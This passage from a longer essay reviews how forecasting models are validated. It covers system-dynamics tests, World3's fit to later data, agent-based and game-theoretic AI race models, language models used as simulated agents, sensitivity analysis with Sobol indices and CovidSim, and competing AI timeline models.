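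The team ranks response speed among the most powerful levers in the model. It therefore suggests, as a policy lesson, that transparency laws could matter more than they appear to if they help governments respond to incidents faster. The seven-year example above shows why response speed could have a large effect. Finding out whether it does across reasonable settings would require a sensitivity analysis, which the team left for later because it had limited time and tools. The team accepts that results which appear only at precise settings would be a sign of error.

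### Tests of structure and behaviour

Practitioners have their own tests for such models. Forrester and Peter Senge published a list of 17 in 1980, covering a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications. Barlas put tests of this kind in order in *Model validation in System Dynamics* (1994) and developed the scheme in a 1996 paper.

The modeller first checks, without running the model, that each equation describes a causal link that exists, has parameters that stand for something real, uses consistent units, and gives a sensible answer when its inputs are extreme. Next the modeller runs the whole model under extreme or altered conditions. Only a model that passes these checks goes on to the behaviour-reproduction test, which compares its output with past data, more on trends and cycles than on exact values. Barlas insists on this order because a model can produce the right behaviour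 for the wrong reasons, so an equation that contradicts a known cause refutes the model even if the output matches the data well.

The small model passes the units test only if the limiter is measured in the same units as AI capability, as the amount of capability that restraint cancels out, because a number of laws can't be subtracted from a level of capability. Both rates are then "per year" and their ratio has no unit, as it should. But no government records regulation in that form, so there are no data from which to estimate b. The test catches few errors in the full model, where every quantity is a number between 0 and 1, because it wouldn't flag an equation that added public anger to lobbying.

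The extreme-conditions test reveals a fault. Suppose strict laws put the limiter at 2 when capacity is 1, and the ratio is 0.5. The gap is −1, so capacity falls to 0.5 after one year and to −0.13 after two. Laws can halt progress, but capacity can't be negative. Setting growth to zero whenever the limiter exceeds capacity fixes this. With no restraint, capacity grows by 50% a year forever and is about 640 million times larger after 50 years, because the equations don't include shortages of chips or electricity.

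Simple checks can also find faults in published work. In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005) applied a full set of tests to a published model of pressure inside injured brains. One hour of checking units turned up missing conversion factors and several scaling factors with no real-world meaning. Nine hours of extreme-condition tests showed how far each input could move before the results became unreliable. Sensitivity analysis took 37 hours and led to no changes. The faults were real, but the ranking of the tests by benefit is tentative because they judged the benefits themselves, on a single model.

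### A close fit to the past

Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, presented at the International System Dynamics Conference in 2025, relies much more on past data. It simulates unemployment and inequality in the United States from 2000 to 2035, linking AI investment to productivity, automation, wages, wealth and government policy. The typical error against past data is 2.1% for AI investment, 1.4% for wealth, 2.8% for unemployment and 0.2% for inequality.

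These low errors are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. The model measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The coefficient rose from 0.411 in 2000 to 0.447 in 2024. If the rise was steady, a model that held the coefficient at the midpoint throughout would have a typical error of about 2.4%. A straight line, which involves no theory of AI, would have a much smaller error.

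The close fit for unemployment is puzzling. American unemployment roughly doubled after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2020, but none of the model's feedback loops includes a banking crisis or a pandemic. Either the comparison uses smoothed data or some other input reflects those shocks. In both cases, the fit is very little evidence of whether AI causes unemployment in the way the model assumes.

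Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, calls historical fit a necessary but weak test, because a modeller can fit any set of data as closely as desired. He argues that the source of an error matters as well as its size, since a model with an error of only 2% can still rest on a false cause. In his own model of the American energy economy, the typical error for private investment was 11.7%. Nearly 90% of the squared error came from mismatches in individual years, because actual investment rose and fell with a business cycle that he had deliberately left out of the model. Only 2% of the squared error came from a difference between the simulated and actual averages. An error as large as 12% can therefore be harmless in a model of long-run growth.

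The conference model's forecasts depend on breaks in past trends. AI investment grew roughly 15% a year between 2000 and 2024, from $3.8 billion to about $104 billion, but the model has it grow only 3.5% a year after that, to $152 billion by 2035. As with time horizons, data from the steep part of a curve are a poor guide to where it will flatten. The data contain no record of the proposed AI taxes, hiring quotas and dividends, so their simulated benefits follow from the strengths Moosavihaghighi assigned to them.

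*Economic World Model* (2026), which simulates an economy by a different method, gives some idea of how much a break can increase a model's error. It reports an error score of 1.31 for 2015–2019, the years used for fitting, and 3.70 for 2020–2025, which include the pandemic. Some of that increase may come from predicting further ahead. Fitting reduced the error by 33% in the earlier years but by only 17% in the later ones.

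The structural tests could have made up for some of this, but Moosavihaghighi applied them lightly. The "extreme condition" test only halves and doubles the inputs, although AI investment had already grown 27-fold in the data. The sensitivity results are available only on request. A verification check should also catch that the 2035 Gini coefficient under the recommended policy is 0.37 in one table and 0.42 in another. This 0.05 difference is large compared with the policy's supposed effect, a fall from 0.49 to 0.42.

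### Fifty years of World3

World3 is one of the few system-dynamics models that can be compared with decades of later data. The model, which underlies *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book whose treatment of scarcity Pindyck criticised, links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Larger populations have more children and more capital allows more investment, so population and capital grow exponentially until land, resources or pollution stop them.

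*The Limits to Growth* presents 12 scenarios and states that they are not predictions. In the "standard run", resources run short, and industry, food and then population collapse. A second scenario doubles the initial resources, and pollution causes the collapse instead. In a third, technology delays decline for much longer, and in a fourth, society changes course and stabilises.

Researchers have since disagreed about which scenario the world is following. Turner found in 2008 and 2012 that the standard run fitted best. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) used a later version of the model and found that the doubled-resources and technology scenarios fitted best. Only one of those two shows a collapse. The stabilised scenario fitted worst, but the differences in fit between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel,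 Kling and colleagues (2023) found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the doubled-resources scenario, with overall error scores of 0.33 and 0.35.

The scenarios are hard to tell apart because they share most of their growth phase, just as all three rows of the small model's table begin with 1.50. Fifty years of data could show that population and industry kept growing roughly as they did in the model, and that the world had not clearly taken the stabilising path, but not what would end the growth or whether a collapse would follow.

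The decisive quantities are the hardest to measure, which limits how much better measurement might help. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) notes that available data cannot easily test the model's assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. These two causes of collapse distinguish the standard run from the doubled-resources scenario. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil-fuel consumption and carbon dioxide in the air as substitutes.

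They also refitted the model, using a program to adjust 35 parameters to match the data. The overall error fell by 18%, although the fit got worse for food and for human welfare. The program raised one parameter, the fraction of people who take part in the labour force, from 0.75 to 1.02 because this improved the overall fit. A fraction above 1 is impossible, since it would mean more workers than people available to work.

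In the refitted model, the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues caution that this timing is unreliable and that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. Governments could therefore learn little about what follows the growth years, even from a model that fits those years well.

In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) points out that the refitted model showed a severe industrial slump by 2025, which did not happen. He suspects the pandemic distorted the data, and raises the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes so that simulated industry follows the world's vehicle production. This moves the peak later. The adjustment may be right, since nobody knows the true stock, but it also means that a missed date counts against one parameter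 rather than against the theory of collapse. Warm tried three values for the stock and could not tell which was best, because that depends on how many vehicles the world makes between 2026 and 2028.

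## Agent-based models: simulated firms, states and people

World3 reduces humanity to a few totals, so it cannot show how one firm or government reacts to another. An agent-based model simulates individual actors instead. Each agent can represent a person, a firm or a state, and has characteristics and a decision rule. At every step, agents apply their rules to their surroundings and affect one another. The program repeats this many times, and the modeller looks for patterns in the result. A well-known example is CovidSim, which simulated the spread of Covid-19 through the British population.

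The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a much simpler model in the 1990s to study why cultures stay different. His agents are villages on a square grid. Each has five attributes, such as dress or language, and each attribute can take 15 values. At each step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute at random. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first village copies the neighbour's value for an attribute on which they differ. The run ends when every pair of neighbours has either all attributes or none in common.

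In Axelrod's model, every exchange makes two neighbouring villages more alike, but distinct cultures can survive because villages with nothing in common never influence each other. The number of surviving cultures rises and then falls as the grid of villages gets larger. Axelrod did not write either result into the rules, and modellers call such patterns emergent.

### A race between two firms

Models of AI races replace the villages with developers. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1. If both are equally careful, each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A firm that skips safety precautions always beats a careful one, but it loses everything with probability p. Its expected payoff is 1 − p, so a firm facing a careful rival does better by skipping precautions if p is below 0.5.

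Now suppose the loser keeps a fifth of the prize. Two careful firms still expect 0.5 each, but a reckless firm facing a careful one now expects 0.8 × (1 − p). This is more than 0.5 only if p is below 0.375. These are one firm's expected payoffs when p is 0.4:

| Situation | Winner takes all | Loser keeps a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reckless, against a careful rival | 0.60 | 0.48 |
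| Careful, against a reckless rival | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both firms reckless | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the winner takes all, each firm gains by being reckless whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.30 instead of 0.50. An official would conclude that firms need penalties to keep them careful. If the loser keeps a fifth of the prize, two careful firms have no reason to change, but neither do two reckless firms. A credible agreement to start carefully might then be enough. A better estimate of p would not show which policy is right, because the two conclusions differ on account of how the model divides the prize.

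To turn this game into an agent-based model, the modeller could create 100 firms, pair them off repeatedly and let them copy strategies that earn more. Evolutionary models often use this copying rule:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much more the other strategy earns, and β is how strongly firms respond to the difference. If d is 10 points, a firm almost certainly copies the other strategy when β is 2, but does so only 52% of the time when β is 0.01. The modeller usually adds a small chance that a firm switches strategy at random.

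### What the race models assume

The best-known AI race model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), doesn't require simulation. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster.

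Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving e, the enmity between the two teams, reduces the chance to zero. If e stays at 1 and the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the model, without using any data, that information can make a race more dangerous, though they note that secrecy can also damage trust.

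The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have simulated races to develop AI since 2019. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers give up some payoff in each round, while reckless ones move faster but risk a setback that harms only themselves. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the results of these models. Regulation helps where everyone would be better off if developers were careful but recklessness spreads anyway. In some short races, punishing every unsafe developer reduces welfare because it holds back useful innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) therefore studies a scheme in which developers can promise each other to act safely and only those who break the promise are punished.

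*To regulate or not* gives the lack of data as a reason for modelling. That is a good reason to explore, but without data the line between too much regulation and too little depends entirely on the payoffs the modeller chooses. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most existing models assume the winner takes all, although companies could share safety tests or even profits. In the two-firm example, changing that assumption alone changed the policy.

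Newer models deal more with disasters that harm everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and assumes that safety progresses at a fixed rate, however much they invest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, from ignoring the danger to others and from the contest itself. It also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and find it harder to keep to a safer pace when capabilities are hidden.

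That is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, probably because the teams in their model choose only once. Firms that keep choosing can respond when they see a rival speed up, which gives the rival a reason not to. The two models have conflicting implications for a government deciding whether AI companies should disclose their capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a realistic delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities.

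### People play the game

One experiment has now tested Han's race with human players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when they would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

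With its standard settings, the evolutionary model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) predicts that players will choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%, the two higher maximums. The human players chose Unsafe about equally often in both cases. The data supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered before the experiment: that a higher maximum would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

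Fernández Domingos and Han then found settings that fit the results better. These include a β of 0.01, at which higher payoffs attract only slightly more copying, so much of the improvement comes from adding noise. The model has only four strategies. Two always make the same choice, and the other two start safe or unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, so none depends on who is ahead. The payoffs may help to explain why many people still took risks when the maximum risk was 90%. In a nine-round race at that maximum, against someone who always plays safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the prize with only a 10% chance of losing everything. This earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

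The experiment's most reliable finding is that people respond to their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The main estimate is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for players' first moves, and not significant otherwise. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test them before anyone bases policy on them.

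### Many rules, one pattern

Even a simulation that perfectly reproduced the players' choices wouldn't show why they made them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that an agent-based model shows only that a rule is sufficient to produce a pattern. In Schelling's 1971 model, segregated neighbourhoods emerge from people's preferences about their neighbours. Discriminatory lending, which the model leaves out, can also segregate a city.

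If several AI companies shortened their safety testing in the same year, a modeller could reproduce this with firms that copy successful rivals, firms that retaliate, or firms that ignore each other but all face impatient investors. A public promise of restraint by the leading company might restrain firms that retaliate, but it would not ease the pressure from investors.

Pattern-oriented modelling tries to narrow the choice of rules by requiring a model to reproduce several patterns at once. If a third of all wrong rules match any given pattern, and the matches are independent, only 1 in 81 wrong rules will match four. The patterns therefore need to be of different kinds, because a second average would add little to the first. For the race experiment, they could be the average share of Unsafe choices, the response to an opponent's last move, the effect of falling behind and the variation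 between players.

*The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) puts these patterns at the start of a standard model description. ODD stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Its seven elements cover the model's purpose and patterns, its agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the details of each process. Grimm and colleagues suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does", because many modellers still describe the idea in their heads instead of the code, which leaves the description too vague for anyone to rebuild the model.

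The order of events in a model can matter more than one would expect. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce Axelrod's results in Sugarscape, a much larger model whose agents also move, eat, trade and fight. They call this docking, after the joining of two spacecraft. They fixed Sugarscape's agents in place and gave them Axelrod's copying rule, but kept one difference that seemed small. Sugarscape gives every agent one turn before anyone gets another, while Axelrod's program picks an agent at random each time. If 100 agents share 100 random turns, about 37 get none and 26 get two or more, but Axtell and colleagues had expected most agents to act once per round. They report that this difference affected the results.

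They still found no statistically significant difference between the two models when they varied the number of attributes and values. But with ten runs for each combination, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) distinguishes three standards for a match. The strictest requires identical numbers, the next requires statistically indistinguishable outputs, as in this test, and the loosest requires only that outputs move in the same direction when an input changes. The paper also reports that outsiders have rebuilt very few of the thousands of published agent-based models.

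Rebuilding a model independently is a strong form of verification. It can show that a result follows from the published rules rather than from a bug, but it can't reveal that a rule is wrong if both teams program the same rule.

### Language models as agents

Since 2023 many researchers have replaced the written decision rules with language models. Each model plays a person, company or country and decides what to do, whereas SaferAI used language models to estimate probabilities. These agents can argue, plan and remember, which answers the old complaint that simulated people are too simple.

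Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 of these simulations. In 22, the main test was subjective, usually whether people or another language model found the behaviour believable, and 15 of those had no other kind of test. Most relied on a single run, partly because of cost, although the same language model can give different answers to the same question. At June 2025 prices, a modest simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 per run with a cheap model and $100 with a better one, so the thousand runs needed to vary two settings would have cost $5,000 or $100,000.

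Matching known facts is also weaker evidence than usual when the agents are language models, because their training data may include those facts. Hua and colleagues had language models play countries in simulations of the world wars, then compared the simulated alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. Hiding the countries' names helps only if the model cannot recognise the war from other details.

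Lifelike behaviour is some evidence that an agent can produce plausible words and actions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often treat such behaviour as evidence for the whole simulation, which also depends on how agents influence each other. Even single agents do poorly in stricter tests. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reruns published psychology experiments with language models and finds that they fall short of reproducing human behaviour. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) finds that the simulation gets steadily worse as the agents' opinions move away from a real person's starting point. Such errors could build up over a long run even if every message sounds natural.

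Pham and colleagues had language models play the race game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time. Their averages were similar, but they chose differently: the opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices, while nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's well. Claude Sonnet 5 did respond mainly to its opponent, but chose Unsafe only 22% of the time. People also showed all 11 behaviour patterns the researchers identified, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

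Pham and colleagues also checked whether an agent understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its later choices could also depend on whether the letter P or Q stood for Safe. Stronger models may do much better, but they ran this audit only on Qwen.

Modellers most want these simulations for situations that have never happened, where there is nothing to compare them with. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a system that has simulated more than 19,000 people. Its developers compare the output with census trends, market data and other records, but acknowledge that none of these fully captures the what-if scenarios the system is mainly for. Language-model agents provide stronger evidence about how AI systems themselves will behave in a race, because the agents are then examples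 of what is being studied rather than substitutes for people. Even so, Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

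## Sensitivity analysis and its limits

Without outcomes to check a model against, a modeller can still find out which assumptions most affect its output. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which estimates how widely the output could vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that variation. Modellers often confuse the two.

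A toy forecast shows how both work. Suppose an AI milestone is n doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes d months, so the wait is n × d months. The modeller thinks n is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 11, and d anything from 3 to 7. Three doublings of a ten-hour horizon give two working weeks and eleven give about ten working years, so the range for n covers a real disagreement about what the milestone requires.

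### One input at a time

The most common method is to set every input to its central value, then move one at a time to each end of its range. With n at 7 and d at 5, the wait is 35 months. Moving n alone gives a wait of 15 to 55 months, and moving d alone gives 21 to 49.

The one-at-a-time test never combines a high n with a high d, which can give 77 months, or a low n with a low d, which can give 9. If a program draws both inputs at random, about 11% of the results are above 55 months and 5% are below 15, so roughly one in six falls outside the range that the test showed.

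The problem gets much worse with more inputs. Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 52% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space, and even that figure overstates the coverage, because the method tests points only along ten lines through the ball.

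One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis is adequate if the model is linear, since each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But when Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, they could confirm that the model was linear in only 7%. About a third of the papers used one-at-a-time analysis anyway, and 41% used global methods, which vary the inputs together.

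Modellers understandably vary one input at a time because the result is easy to interpret and the program is less likely to crash. Saltelli and colleagues see the crashes as an advantage of global methods, which vary all the inputs at once, because crashes expose bugs. They report that a global analysis almost always finds some. They also suggest that modellers may have a less innocent reason to avoid global methods, since the resulting range may be too wide to please whoever commissioned the model.

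A one-at-a-time test can show that an input matters, but an input that has no effect in the test may still matter when another input changes too.

### Sharing out the variance

The standard global method divides the output's variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean, into shares called Sobol indices. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, trace the idea to 1905 and credit the mathematician Ilya Sobol' with the full framework, published in 1993.

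An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value:

S = variance of the expected output, given the input / total variance

In the toy forecast, d averages 5, so anyone who knows n expects a wait of 5n months. The variance of a uniform range is its width squared divided by 12, which is 64/12, or 5.33, for n. The variance of 5n is 25 times that, or 133.3. Anyone who knows d expects 7d months, which has a variance of 49 × 16/12, or 65.3. The total variance of n × d is 205.8, which leaves 7.1 that neither input explains alone:

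| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| n alone | 133.3 | 65% |
| d alone | 65.3 | 32% |
| Interaction of n and d | 7.1 | 3% |

The interaction arises because an extra month per doubling matters more when there are more doublings. An input's total index is its first-order index plus all its interactions, which gives 68% for n and 35% for d. These sum to 103% because both include the interaction.

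A high first-order index shows where better evidence would help most, so here researchers should try to agree on what the milestone requires before they refine the doubling time. If an input's total index is near zero, the modeller can hold that input constant.

For a large model, a program estimates these sums. To estimate the total index of d, it runs the model with random values for all the inputs, then changes only d to a new random value and runs the model again, so any change in the output comes from d. It repeats this many times. The estimated total index is half the average squared change, divided by the total variance of the output.

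For a model with ten inputs, one common scheme needs 22 runs per random draw, or 22,000 runs for 1,000 draws. Trying every combination of five values for each input would take 9.8 million runs. Even 22,000 runs can be too expensive. A modest simulation with language-model agents cost $5 per run in 2025, so 22,000 runs would cost $110,000.

The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If d ranged from 1 to 9 instead of 3 to 7, its share would rise from 32% to 62% and the share of n would fall to 32%. The ranking would reverse without any new evidence about AI. Pindyck's complaint about Monte Carlo simulation, that nobody knows the right distributions to draw from, applies here too.

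Dividing the variance into shares for each input assumes that the inputs are independent, which the factors in a cyberattack model probably aren't. Variance is also a poor summary when the main concern is rare, enormous losses. Razavi and colleagues describe methods based on the whole distribution of outputs or on a threshold. A modeller could, for example, separate the runs with more than $500 million of damage from the rest and see which inputs differ between the two groups.

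### A change that no index reports

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as on the faster *AI 2027* curve, the wait becomes 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. With the same ranges for n and d, the average wait falls from 35 months to 25 and the longest possible wait from 77 months to 48. The share of the variance due to n falls from 65% to 49%.

An analyst who had run only the first equation would have reported shares of 65%, 32% and 3%. These shares cover only the variance within that equation and don't reflect the ten-month drop in the average. Because they add up to 100%, they can be mistaken for a complete account of the uncertainty.

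Razavi and colleagues include choices of model structure among the inputs that an analysis can vary. To do this, the modeller adds a switch that picks an equation at random for each run. If the switch picks the two curves equally often, it accounts for 14% of the variance by itself. If it picks the faster curve one time in ten, it accounts for 4%. The switch brings structural uncertainty into the analysis, but its importance depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, and it covers only the equations somebody thought of.

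### CovidSim

A thorough sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, the epidemic model that helped turn British policy towards suppressing Covid-19 in March 2020, shows the method's strengths and limits. The model had 940 parameters, many of which had no role in simulating Covid-19. In 2021 a team from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland consulted CovidSim's developers, varied 60 of the parameters and kept the 19 that most affected its output.

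The team ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios, using a method that tests more values only for parameters that prove influential. Testing every combination of even three values for each of 19 parameters would have taken more than a billion runs.

In the stricter scenario, the original parameter values gave 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The team's average was almost twice that figure, and its distribution included totals five or six times as high as the original. The team also compared the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the inputs and the output. It was about 0.2 for the average input. For the output, it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so CovidSim roughly tripled the relative uncertainty in the first case and doubled it in the second.

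Most of the 940 parameters had little effect on the forecasts. Three accounted for about half the variance in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between becoming infected and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people began to isolate. Anyone trying to improve the forecasts in 2020 would have found that list very useful.

But neither scenario's range captured the actual death toll well, and the stricter scenario gave far too few deaths. The team had fixed two values within each scenario, the virus's basic rate of spread and the number of intensive-care cases that switched restrictions on and off, and changing these altered the results a great deal. The team concluded that uncertainty about parameters was only part of the problem, and that the scenario and the structure of CovidSim needed examining too. It also pointed out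 that the developers had never claimed their settings would match later deaths. The developers' main message was that Britain would need several measures at once.

The death count revealed the gap within months. A model of AI catastrophe could have equally narrow ranges and a well-executed sensitivity analysis, but there would be no data to show that something was missing.

### Eight parameters or thirty-three

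A smaller model may be better if large ones are hard to examine. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built one in about 15 hours, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model was its sensitivity to the parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

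The smaller model does without time horizons. Its central equation is:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so they can put twice as much effort into each if f is 50%, and a hundred times as much if f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As software and computing power improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

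The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. METR also ran a global sensitivity analysis, varying each parameter while drawing the others at random. The two parameters that delayed the date most were β and the efficiency gain needed to raise automation from 50% to 73% of tasks, which ranges from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold in the model. A β of 0.9, near the top of its range, still gave a date of 2034. Only high values of both parameters pushed the date past 2036.

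The simpler model is easier to understand than one with 33 parameters, and it gives researchers two clear things to measure. But part of its stability comes from leaving out the disputed growth factor. METR calls this a deliberately conservative assumption and thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to pin the factor down. That is a fair reason to look for a better measure, but whether progress will speed up in this way remains an open question, and a model that omits the factor can't show how much it matters. One early reader thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040.

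### Does detail make estimates worse?

*Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) supports Kwa's preference for fewer parameters. Puy and colleagues argue that a model's effective dimensions matter, rather than the number of parameters in its code. Their first measure of effective dimensions counts the parameters with a total index above 5%, and their second is the size of the largest groups of interacting parameters needed to explain 99% of the variance. The toy forecast scores 2 on both, because n and d each have a total index above 5% and their separate effects explain only 97% of the variance.

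Puy and colleagues generated more than two million artificial models and found that the relative spread of a model's output tended to grow as they added parameters and interactions. Adding parameters without adding higher-order interactions did not necessarily increase the spread.

Puy and colleagues also examined a model of radioactive waste leaking from a repository through a surrounding buffer into the rock, and then into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to two, then five, then six along the way, and uncertainty increases most when the waste enters the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people eventually receive, which the model can hardly predict. An AI regulator could similarly limit a measured capability or the rate of successful misuse in tests, rather than expected deaths. The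 limit would then apply to a less uncertain quantity, though someone would still have to argue that it keeps the final harm acceptable.

In The Conversation, Puy places the burden of proof on modellers who believe extra detail makes estimates more accurate. The research doesn't quite justify this, because it measures the spread of estimates, and estimates with a narrow spread can still be wrong. If the toy forecaster fixes d at 5 months, the standard deviation falls from 14.3 months to 11.5, but only because the forecast now ignores uncertainty about d.

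Puy and colleagues illustrate this with estimates of how much water farmers will need for irrigation. A modeller must choose among about 50 equations for evaporation from a reference crop, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues added a random switch between those two, the model became only slightly more complex, but its output became much more uncertain. The wider range better reflects the real uncertainty, and they criticise modellers who pick a single equation and ignore the rest.

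The AI Futures Project defends detailed models by arguing that a forecaster who extrapolates a single trend cannot account for a slowdown in chip production, or for AI speeding up its own development, without modelling those causes. A detailed model also lets readers see the forecasters' reasons and change the guesses they disagree with. Some questions also require more detail. METR's model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so METR does not use it to predict what happens after AI takes over research, which the AI Futures Model is meant to predict. METR accepts that complex models can be more accurate.

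Puy and colleagues also think detail can help explore what a theory implies, since it may reveal unexpected behaviour, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Extra detail is worth adding when the new part has its own evidence, such as chip production records for computing power. If it is only another guess, it mostly adds uncertainty, and the modeller may do better to keep the model small and state the missing cause beside the result.

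### When several models agree

Comparing models built by different teams can reveal structural uncertainty that analyzing a single model would not. METR did a version of this and concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were "fairly robust to simplifications". It also suggested that any reasonable timeline model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

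Agreement among models is weaker evidence when the models share assumptions. Suppose four models each have a typical error of four years. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of two years. If half of each model's squared error comes from an assumption they all make, the average has a typical error of 3.2 years, and adding more models of the same kind cannot reduce it below 2.8.

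Kwa built METR's model by simplifying the AI Futures Model, so the two have much in common. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses taken from other timeline models and from asking around, so some of the same opinions went into both. Comparing the models shows that the early-2030s dates did not depend on the parts he removed, but it does little to test the assumptions he kept.

Older models also have a common basis. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, a later model by Tom Davidson, and GATE all estimate the computing power required for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, Cotra's report gave a median of 2050 and Davidson's model gave 2040. With newer data, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE gives 2034. If the comparison with the brain is badly wrong, all three models' dates are wrong in the same direction,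 even if they agree.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. If two models give different dates, their builders can give both the same inputs, then swap one equation at a time until the dates match, which identifies the assumption worth debating. Kwa has made a good start by listing the differences between his model and the larger one. He notes that one difference, the way labour and computing power combine, pushes towards earlier dates, while the others do not.

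### Auditing the modeller

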